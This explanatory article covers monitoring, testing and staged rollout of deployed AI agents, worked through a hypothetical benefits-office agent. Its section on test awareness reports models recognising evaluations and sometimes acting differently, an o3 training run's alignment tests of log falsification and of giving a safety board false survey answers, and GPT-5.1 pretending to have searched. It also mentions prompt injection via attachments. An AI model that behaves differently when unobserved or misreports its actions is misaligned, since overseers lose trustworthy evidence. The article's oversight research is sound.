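# Continuous monitoring and iterative development of deployed AI agents

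## What continuous monitoring and iterative development mean for an AI agent

Continuous monitoring and iterative development are linked practices for managing AI agents after deployment. An AI agent, or agentic system, is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payments. Continuous monitoring means repeatedly or constantly measuring the system's behaviour and effects while it is in use. Iterative development means changing the system in steps, each depending on what the earlier ones revealed. Both practices are responses to the fact that an agent can behave differently in use than in tests, so an organisation that checks it only once, before launch, has limited grounds for trusting it a year later. Public bodies have only recently begun to write guidance on the subject, and the vocabulary is unsettled. The *Model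 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that even "agent" has no agreed definition.

### One case, followed through an agent

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. An AI agent in a public benefits office handles 10,000 cases a month and makes about 20 tool calls in each, or about 200,000 a month. A tool call is a request from the agent to another piece of software, such as a database look-up. The agent may read claimants' records, write letters, change addresses and propose repayments, but an officer decides whether to order each repayment.

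Suppose a claimant writes to report that she has moved and taken a part-time job. The agent's model, a large language model, receives her message along with standing instructions in which the office sets out the agent's role and rules. The model first requests her record. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. Further calls compare the new address with a register, write it into the database, and fetch her wages and past payments. The sums suggest she was overpaid, so the agent files a proposal for repayment and sends her a letter. It also retrieves a note that she needs large print from its memory, the stored information that carries over between runs. Permissions determine which of these calls succeed, and the payment system is set to accept proposals from the agent but not orders.

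The order of the steps matters because if the agent sends the letter before it changes the address, details of the claimant's income go to whoever now lives in her old flat.

With a chatbot, the officer would paste in the message, get a draft letter back and do the rest herself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, describes the main chat assistants as carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next prompt. Fixed automation can update an address the same way every time a certain field on a form changes, but it can't handle a move that the claimant mentions in the fourth paragraph of a letter. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) rates the governance load as low for fixed automation, medium for chat assistants and high for agents, because an agent makes a new plan on each run and a failed guardrail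 can lead to a wrong action. The comparable failure in a chat assistant is a wrong answer, which the user may still catch.

These are points on a scale, and a single agent can sit at several of them. The benefits agent changes addresses on its own but needs an officer for repayments. IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach the goal. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that the operator can adjust for each task and each tool, so evidence can justify raising or lowering it.

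If nobody intervened during its 20 calls, the benefits agent would be among the more autonomous agents that organisations were running in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always reviews coverage, medical necessity and risk in that order and can choose how to proceed only within each task. The sample probably overrepresents the researchers' own networks, and the data stop in November 2025, so the percentages describe a selected group at one point in time.

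Some authorities would advise against using the benefits agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing a claimant's address and starting a debt claim against her are hard to describe that way. Governments are exploring such uses all the same. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance, and IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent entered personal details that the application did not need. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step, and could see that it sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had.

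### Monitoring and its neighbours

Two organisations usually share responsibility for an agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, here the benefits office, uses it and is accountable for that use. Before launch they carry out pre-deployment validation, which means tests and reviews to judge whether the system is fit for a stated use. The office might run the agent on 500 closed cases and compare the results with what its officers decided. If the results are good, the office predicts that the agent will do well on next year's cases, and it uses monitoring to check whether that prediction is correct.

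*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, a pilot with 100 real claimants already needs monitoring, which is earlier than many project plans assume. The paper counts any type of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, and sorts it into six categories that range from whether the system still functions as intended to its large-scale effects on people.

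Logging means keeping records. An agent's basic record is the trace, which covers one run with its inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and software versions. Monitoring needs traces, but an office can store all of them without monitoring the agent. Suppose the post office normally returns 100 of the agent's 10,000 monthly letters as undeliverable, but returns 250 after a software update because the agent has begun to pick up landlords' addresses from letterheads. Each trace looks normal by itself because the address is plausible, the write succeeded and the letter was sent. The fault shows only when somebody counts the returned letters, compares the count with last month's and is responsible for finding out why it rose. Commercial products do not always provide the monitoring tools this requires. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 12 of its 30 agents gave users no monitoring of their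 usage, or only a notice when they reached the rate limit, and that for many business agents the public information left it unclear whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

An audit is a periodic check by someone outside the daily operation. Auditors might sample 200 cases a quarter to check whether the letters were lawful and whether the office is measuring the right things, which can't be determined from its dashboard alone. Faults can go unnoticed between audits. If one begins the day after a quarterly audit and nothing else catches it, about 30,000 cases pass before the auditors return. The time or number of cases between the first harmful behaviour and its discovery is called the detection delay, and a main purpose of monitoring is to shorten it.

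Human approval applies to single actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* distinguishes approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent only when a risk signal appears. A system of this size makes too many tool calls for people to approve them all. At 30 seconds per call, 200,000 calls a month would take nearly 1,700 hours, the work of about eleven full-time officers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same conclusion for long chains of action and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility. If one case in 20 leads to a repayment proposal, the office has 500 proposals to review each month, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each. That is feasible, but it leaves about 199,500 calls that no one has approved and that only monitoring and audits cover.

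The office also can't take the approvals at face value. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. There is some evidence that approvals become a formality over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting an agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when in a rush. Experience may partly correct for this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own products, and according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users interrupted more often when something looked unusual. The people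 in both studies worked largely with software, where a bad change is often noticed quickly, but a benefits officer with 40 proposals in her queue may get no such signal.

The remedy is to monitor the approvals too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists suitable measures, including how long reviewers take, what share of proposals they edit or reject, and how often they spot deliberately wrong proposals that the testers have blocked from taking effect. If officers in the example approve 499 of 500 repayments and spend nine seconds on each, the office has reason to check whether the proposals were good or the officers read them poorly.

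### What makes development iterative

An office that installs a new version of its agent every Friday is developing it iteratively only if something learned from claimants during the week could delay that release, take a permission away from the agent or end the service. Otherwise, the office is collecting information and releasing software as two unconnected activities.

Findings have this power only if three conditions are met. Someone must have the authority to act on them, even against the wishes of the team that built the agent. There must be gates, which are decision points with criteria set in advance for continuing, holding or going back. And there must be a way to roll back the agent to an earlier version or a narrower set of permissions. A rollback stops further harm from the same cause but does not recall the 150 extra letters that went to landlords, so limiting the size of each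 step matters as much as rolling back quickly.

IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced coding agents in October 2025. GovTech gave them to its own employees first, only for systems that were not critical infrastructure, and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and tested its guardrails with simulated attacks. It is now widening access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech also changed the design in response to users' experience. Constant requests for approval were wearing them down, so it let them run some commands without asking each time, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. But the lessons IMDA lists all made the agents easier to run or adopt. Its published account includes no finding that led GovTech to narrow or stop the rollout, so it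 doesn't show how GovTech would respond to one.

### Where the practices come from

These methods come from software operations. Software teams combined writing programs with running them, testing every change automatically and constantly measuring the live service. This approach is called DevOps, from "development" and "operations", and Rao and colleagues say the field converged on it around 2008. A machine-learning model, however, can get worse even when its code stays the same. For example, a model trained on last year's claims to flag suspicious ones may misjudge this year's. Drift is the general word for changes over time, in a system's behaviour or in the conditions it meets, that make earlier test results less informative. MLOps, the machine-learning version of DevOps, brought automated monitoring to machine-learning systems.

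Rao and colleagues think such tools provide only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. The letter to the old flat shows why, since the server responded quickly, no program crashed, and the database accepted every entry. An agent also chooses its own steps, so it can handle two similar cases differently, and its errors affect people outside the organisation, whom server statistics don't cover. Firms have started to use the term AgentOps for tools that address these problems.

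Medicine has longer experience with harm of that kind. A drug trial is a form of validation that can miss harm in two well-known ways. It is too small to detect rare effects reliably. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients on the drug has about a three-in-four chance of containing no case. It may also leave out the group at risk, as happened with thalidomide, which pregnant women took around 1960 and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Several countries then set up systems for doctors to report suspected harm from medicines on sale, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and regulators later applied similar duties to medical devices. This tradition contributed reports from outside the maker's organisation and an authority that can restrict or withdraw a product it has already approved. Article 12 of the European Union's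 AI Act will apply the idea to AI by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly to support monitoring after sale.

Agents are harder to oversee than drugs in some ways and easier in others. A drug's composition stays the same from month to month, but a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight. However, an agent's deployer can keep a record of every action it takes, which no drug maker has for its patients, and can switch the agent off everywhere within minutes. Public reports are likely to be less useful for agents, because patients know they took a drug, while a claimant who receives an incorrect letter may not know that an agent wrote it.

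### The loop

Together the practices form a loop of five steps: limit, observe, decide, change, extend. The office first limits the benefits agent, perhaps by running it in shadow mode, on real cases but without letting its actions take effect, and then by giving it 200 cases a month and no permission to change addresses. It observes the traces, returned letters, complaints and officers' rejections. It decides at a gate, using criteria it wrote down before it saw the results. A funder can tie its instalments to the same gate, which is called staged funding. The office then makes any changes needed, reruns its regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works, and tries the new version on a small share of cases in a canary release that it can quickly reverse. It may then extend the agent's reach by adding cases or one more permission, and a series of such conditional extensions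 is a staged rollout. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance likewise makes continuous evaluation the basis for both widening and narrowing an agent's scope. If returned letters double in the month after the agent gains permission to change addresses, the office removes that permission and starts the next round without it.

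## Why passing a test once is not enough

Suppose the benefits agent passes its pre-launch test without a single error. Limits, monitoring and gates cost money and slow the rollout, so a finance director could reasonably ask why the office still needs them. The answer is an argument with four premises:

1. A test covers few cases, so it can miss failures that are common enough to matter.
2. An agent takes many steps in each case, so small error rates per step add up.
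3. The agent and its surroundings change after the test.
4. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test.

If these four premises are true, a passed test supports a limited claim for a limited time. The premises are independent, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the other three.

### Premise 1: a test covers few cases

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose the office tests the agent on n cases that it picks at random from its workload. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

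(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, a failure rate of almost 1% is still compatible with the result, which for the benefits agent means up to 100 failed cases a month. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, or 60 cases a month. Lowering it to one case in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases, which is three months of the office's entire workload.

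The limit on the failure rate is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of claimants need large print, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. The shortcut 3/n doesn't work for such small numbers, but solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives a limit of 39%, so the agent could be failing more than a third of these claimants without the test showing it.

A single clean run on a closed case also shows only one of the things the agent might have done with it, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a review of earlier research, cites work in which outputs diverged by more than 20–30% on multi-step reasoning tasks.

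1% is the worst plausible value, and the true value is probably lower. An office that has used a similar agent for a year without trouble may expect far fewer than 100 failures a month, but it knows the year went well only because somebody monitored the agent.

Another objection is that good testers choose hard cases, which reveal more faults per case than random ones. But hard cases are a poor guide to how often faults will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts based on prompts that had caused trouble in the past got the direction right 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Forecasts based on a sample of ordinary conversations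 got it right 92% of the time.

An office therefore needs both kinds of case, and the rule of three applies only to the random ones. The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. An officer who checks a letter's tone but not its address will count the letter sent to the old flat as a success.

### Premise 2: errors add up over steps

The benefits agent makes about 20 tool calls per case. If each call succeeds 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of a run without errors is 0.995^20, or about 90%. About 950 of the 10,000 monthly cases would then contain at least one error. To complete 99% of cases without errors, the office would have to cut the failure rate per call from one in 200 to one in 2,000. If a model update lowers the success rate per call from 99.5% to 99%, a drop testers could easily overlook, the share of error-free cases falls to 82%.

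Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose one record in 200 is garbled, and the agent gets all 20 calls wrong in those cases and none wrong in the others. The average call still succeeds 99.5% of the time, but now 99.5% of cases are also free of errors. At the other extreme, no case has more than one error, and 10% of cases have one. The same success rate per call could therefore mean anywhere from 50 to 1,000 faulty cases a month, and assuming independence gives a result near the high end. To find out where its agent falls in that range, the office has to test whole runs rather than single calls.

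One error can also cause others. Vinay describes how a model can invent a fact in fluent language, and other components then act on it because nothing marks it as false. In the benefits agent, a wrong wage figure at the sixth call could lead to a miscalculated overpayment at the twelfth and a letter demanding the wrong sum at the eighteenth. If the office measured the 99.5% on calls with correct inputs, these later errors don't reduce the number of error-free runs, because they occur only in runs that already contain an error, but they do make those runs worse.

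Agents can, however, recover from mistakes. If a database rejects a badly formed request, the agent can read the error message and try again. If the benefits agent repaired four out of five errors before they had any effect, the failure rate per call would drop to 0.1% and about 98% of cases would end well. But the agent can only repair errors it detects. A database that accepts the landlord's address returns the same confirmation as it would for the right one, and once a letter has been mailed, no later call can get it back.

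A test of whole runs can show how errors compound and how the agent recovers from them, but only if the test environment reacts as the real one would. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents in which stand-ins replaced the tools that store or change data and returned invented responses in the right format. The tests completed 100 runs in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But the paper acknowledges that they did not test the backend's behaviour, delays, stored data or side effects. A benefits office would also have to use stand-ins, because a test that changed real claimants' addresses could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

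### Premise 3: the system changes after the test

The office tests one combination of model, instructions, tools and memory in March. By September, the developer may have replaced the model, the address register may have moved flat numbers to a separate field, and the agent's memory may hold thousands of notes that didn't exist during the test. What people send the agent also changes. A charity might publish a template letter that hundreds of claimants copy, or someone might discover that the agent follows instructions hidden in attachments (prompt injection). Vinay's review covers most of these problems, including faults after model updates and changes to tools' data formats, but it contains no new measurements of how common they are.

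Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median type, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, though the largest shifts tended to come with a new model. The researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users, because OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. Whatever the cause, a failure rate measured in March can be wrong by May, even if the model still has the same name.

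*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) claims that conventional tests of fewer than 50 turns capture only 25% of the cases in which agents eventually drift. The paper models teams of agents in 847 workflows (412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance), which ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127. It uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline and measures drift with an index that combines 12 measures, such as the consistency of answers, the order of tool calls and the frequency of human corrections, over windows of 50 interactions. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and between interactions 52 and 114 in the middle half of cases. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions.

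All of these data are simulated, so the results depend on the assumptions Rath built into the simulation. No separate analysis supports the 25% figure. It seems to restate the lower quartile for when drift began in the simulation, because if a quarter of cases begin to drift by interaction 52, a test that stops just before interaction 50 will catch roughly a quarter of them. A test that short couldn't fill even one of the index's windows. The 25% figure is therefore not a sound basis for an office's planning.

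The mechanisms Rath proposes are plausible, and an office can check for them. Irrelevant material builds up in the text the model works from, and the agent's outputs become its later inputs, so small quirks reinforce themselves. The benefits agent starts each case afresh and finishes after about 20 calls, so these problems would mainly affect it through the memory it keeps between cases. If it wrongly records that a claimant lives with a partner, it may rely on that note every time she writes.

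The office could limit change by freezing the version, which means keeping the model, instructions and tools the same and testing any update before accepting it. This is worth doing where the vendor allows it, because the results from March then still describe the software in use. But the claimants, the attackers and the law will still change. A frozen agent with last year's benefit rates in its instructions will miscalculate every overpayment once the new rates apply, and a security hole will stay open until someone unfreezes the agent to fix it.

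New information can also weaken an old assessment. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the alignment-related risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A deployer that had relied on the earlier rating would have had to reconsider, even if its own system had not changed.

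### Premise 4: models can behave differently when they recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It undermines a test only if the model also acts differently as a result, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that models can recognise tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise in evaluation awareness during an experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes it further. The run was part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it falsifies a log to avoid a penalty. The model's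 written reasoning referred to being in such a test in 2% of samples at the start of the run and 20.6% by the end. The run included no training on alignment tasks. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero, so the model had not begun to call every test an alignment test.

More recent models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38%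 of real conversations.

The models seem to rely heavily on superficial cues. Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it mostly picked up on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated format from context in 5,733 prompts, and the best open model then scored only 0.622. This suggests that a careful tester could remove many of the clues. In the benefits office, these clues might be claimants called Test Person 14, birthdays that all fall on 1 January, and letters with no spelling mistakes.

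It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but several experiments indicate that they sometimes do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which inserting or deleting a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, according to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic added that these signals may be part of how the model recognises misuse in general, in which case they would also be active in real use.

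Other results point to small effects. The same review cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing such thoughts had at most a small influence on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. One alignment test from the o3 training run checked whether the model would give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Reasoning about oversight increased during the run, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. In many of the alignment tests, that rate stayed similarly high or rose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently, which may explain these results. The direction of the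 effect also varies. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests doesn't settle whether the model noticed it was being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real use in the internal activity of all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would contain one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that models very rarely mentioned a test, and considered it likely that models sometimes noticed a test without mentioning it.

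OpenAI had the same problem with its log-falsification test. Between the end of capability training and release, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unstated. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

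This shows that the test may have an error of unknown size and direction, which more cases of the same kind won't reduce, though it doesn't show that a benefits agent would deliberately behave differently for its testers. Going from 300 to 3,000 test cases lowers the rule-of-three limit to 0.1%, but if all 3,000 claimants are called Test Person, the agent could still behave differently towards real people. A simple check is to run the same 200 cases twice, once in the test format and once in the form real letters arrive in, and compare the results.

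### Simulating use before launch

Testers can respond to these problems by making the test more like real use. Williams and colleagues did this with a method they call deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 types of misbehaviour in the replies. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and checked the forecast with the same graders once the model was in use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

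The simulation removed most of the signs of a test. Rates on three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In a retrospective check, the simulation would also have revealed a new type of misbehaviour before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. With an error that large, the benefits office might expect 3 faulty tool calls a month and get more than 60. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least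 1.5, which are the changes an office most needs to know about in advance. The researchers attribute their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because something has to respond to their tool calls without exposing live systems to an untested agent. Williams and colleagues used a second model to generate the tool responses. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only access to some services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the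 extra material, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

A benefits office could try something similar with its own traces. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that replays real cases to a new model with the recorded tool results and compares the old and new conclusions at every step. This works well as long as the new model makes the same tool calls. If it looks up the claimant's employer where the old model looked up her wages, there is no recorded result to give it.

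Even a very good simulation can miss failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about one in ten. Their method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show what a claimant does after receiving a confusing letter. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Old conversations also contain few situations that test a permission the agent has just received.

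The method also needs records of recent use. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An office launching its first agent has only cases its officers handled, and those contain no replies to agent-written letters. The best available test before a launch therefore depends on data from monitoring the previous version.

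### Proving properties formally

Formal verification seems to avoid the problem of sampling, because engineers state a requirement mathematically and prove that a program meets it for every possible input. This is realistic for parts of the benefits agent. For example, a small program enforces the rule that the payment system accepts proposals from the agent but not orders, and an engineer could prove that no input gets an order past that program. The proof would hold regardless of how few cases the office had tested, which model it used, or whether the model recognised a test.

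The rest of the agent is much harder to prove correct. To prove that every letter goes to the right address, the office would need a mathematical definition of "the right address" that covers cases such as a claimant who mentions her move in the fourth paragraph of her message. Existing methods also can't prove this kind of claim about a large language model's output. Rath mentions mathematical guarantees against drift only as a subject for future research.

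A proof also doesn't cover the people around the program. If officers approve every proposal within nine seconds, the agent is in effect ordering repayments, even though the proof about the payment system is still correct. Proofs are best suited to hard limits on what an agent can do, so the office has a reason to enforce its most important rules through permissions, which engineers can prove something about, rather than through instructions that the model may misread.

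### What a passed test is worth

The office should still test the agent thoroughly before launch. If the agent mishandles 2% of cases, a test of 300 random cases has a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure. Fixing the fault before launch spares about 200 claimants a month. Monitoring would find it only after some of them had received the wrong letter.

The office should record the result together with its limits. "The agent passed" is too vague to be useful six months later. A better entry would read: "The agent had no failures in 300 random cases from January and February, so its failure rate is probably below 1%. The test used the model and instructions as of 1 March and a simulated payment system. The result is not valid for claimants who need large print, because the sample included only six. It expires when the model, tools or permissions change, or when the new benefit rates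 take effect in April, whichever comes first."

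## What to record and measure once an agent is live

The benefits office should decide what to measure before it decides what to keep, because storing traces is not the same as monitoring. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, is a useful starting point. It sorts monitoring into six categories and lists the difficulties that practitioners have with each.

### Six categories of monitoring

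Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from 23 papers, then presented them to practitioners in three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 staff of federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (They give the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from an expanded set of 87 papers into categories and problems. The study catalogues what people find difficult but doesn't test whether any way of monitoring works, and it covers literature only up to June 2025.

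The table applies each category to the benefits agent, with one invented measure per row.

| Category | Question it answers | A measure for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of 200 random awards that match an officer's own calculation |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of runs that stop because the address register fails to answer |
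| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of recipients who phone to ask what a letter means |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of attachments with hidden instructions that the agent followed |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Share of repayment letters that state the right to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Change in the share of eligible people who stop claiming |

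The workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. An office that based its monitoring on the published research might therefore be well prepared for hidden instructions in attachments but not know whether claimants understand their letters.

Each of these measures needs a baseline to show whether a result is alarming. Participants asked how to set one, how far a result may stray from it before someone acts, and what to do then. The benefits office can measure its own baseline before launch, while officers still calculate every award. If two officers working separately disagree on 3% of cases, an agent that disagrees with an officer on 3% is doing about as well as a colleague would.

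No single organisation sees the whole system. The developer doesn't know what the agent does in the benefits office unless the office reports it, and the office can't inspect the model. The records of a single case may be split among the software vendor, the address register, the payment system and the firm that prints the letters. The contract determines whether the vendor has to hand over its part. The office has no record of some uses, such as when an officer pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot on her personal account.

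Costs and weak incentives make these problems worse. One participant said that developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring long agent tasks, the extra cost of human reviewers, and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for. Rao and colleagues leave several basic questions open, including how often to measure and who has to fix the problems found. The office has to answer these questions, so it should give each measure in the table an owner and a date.

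### What a trace contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. It warns that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions come from several places. It recommends recording how the grader reached its verdict, since a faulty grade can make a good run look bad. The following trace covers the claimant who reported a move and a part-time job. Each event is timestamped so that a reviewer can see whether the letter went out before or after the address change.

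| Field | Entry in this run | What the office can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Case key and run number | K-7731, run 48,213 | Connecting the run to a later appeal without naming the claimant |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools and benefit rates as of 1 March | Finding other runs that the same fault may have affected |
| Inputs | Her message, the standing instructions, a note that she needs large print | Establishing what the agent had to work with |
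| Tool calls | Wage look-up for her number, past eight weeks | Finding wrong parameters, such as another claimant's number |
| Raw results | "Amount 300, period code 2" | Checking the agent's reading against the source |
| Permission checks | Repayment proposal allowed | Finding attempts to exceed the agent's role |
| Stated reasoning | "She earns £300 a week" | Looking for the cause of an error |
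| Approval | Officer 14, nine minutes, no edits | Checking that the review was more than a formality |
| Output | The letter as sent, with its address | Judging tone, accuracy and delivery |
| Grade | Pass, with the grader's version and scoring rules | Rechecking the verdict if the grader proves faulty |
| Outcome | Empty until an appeal or correction | Learning whether the decision was right |

The agent's stated reasoning is useful but doesn't reliably explain what caused an action, since models often leave out relevant considerations. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security research, also calls for tamper-evident traces, which show whether anyone has altered them. This matters because the office may have to defend a decision with a record it created itself.

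### A run in which every step looks right

Suppose this claimant earns £300 a fortnight and has worked for eight weeks, so she has earned £1,200. Her benefit falls by 50p for every pound she earns, which means that the office has overpaid her £600. The agent handles the case as follows:

1. It fetches her record, and the name and number match.
2. It compares her new address with the register and saves it correctly.
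3. It asks the wage register for the past eight weeks and receives a valid answer, "amount 300, period code 2".
4. It looks up the current rule, which is 50p per pound.
5. It multiplies £300 by eight, halves the result and gets £1,200, which is correct arithmetic.
6. It files a proposal for £1,200, as its permissions allow.
7. An officer spends nine minutes on the sum, finds no mistake and approves it.
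8. The letter goes to the right address in large print.

But period code 2 means the amount covers two weeks. The agent treated fortnightly pay as weekly pay, so the office is now demanding £600 too much. No tool returned an error. The officer repeated the agent's calculation but did not check its reading of the register, so her review could not have caught the mistake.

An agent's work can pass an automated check and still be wrong. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of factories, and a gate checked that each model ran. Every failed attempt that didn't hit a limit produced a model that passed the gate and gave a wrong answer. Three of those models used the wrong unit of time. The gate blocked none of the 216 runs that included it, and it caught four of the 45 defects that researchers planted in correct models. A model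 with the wrong time unit is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the original specification could expose the error.

The error may also surface long after it happens. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose command to enter a folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent therefore assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23.

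The benefits office could catch its wage error with a rule that compares the agent's total with the year-to-date earnings in the register, but someone has to think of that rule first. Even without it, once one claimant complains, the office can search the raw results in its traces for period code 2 and find everyone else who received a wrong demand. It could not do this if it had kept only the agent's summary, "earns £300 a week", because the summary leaves out the period code.

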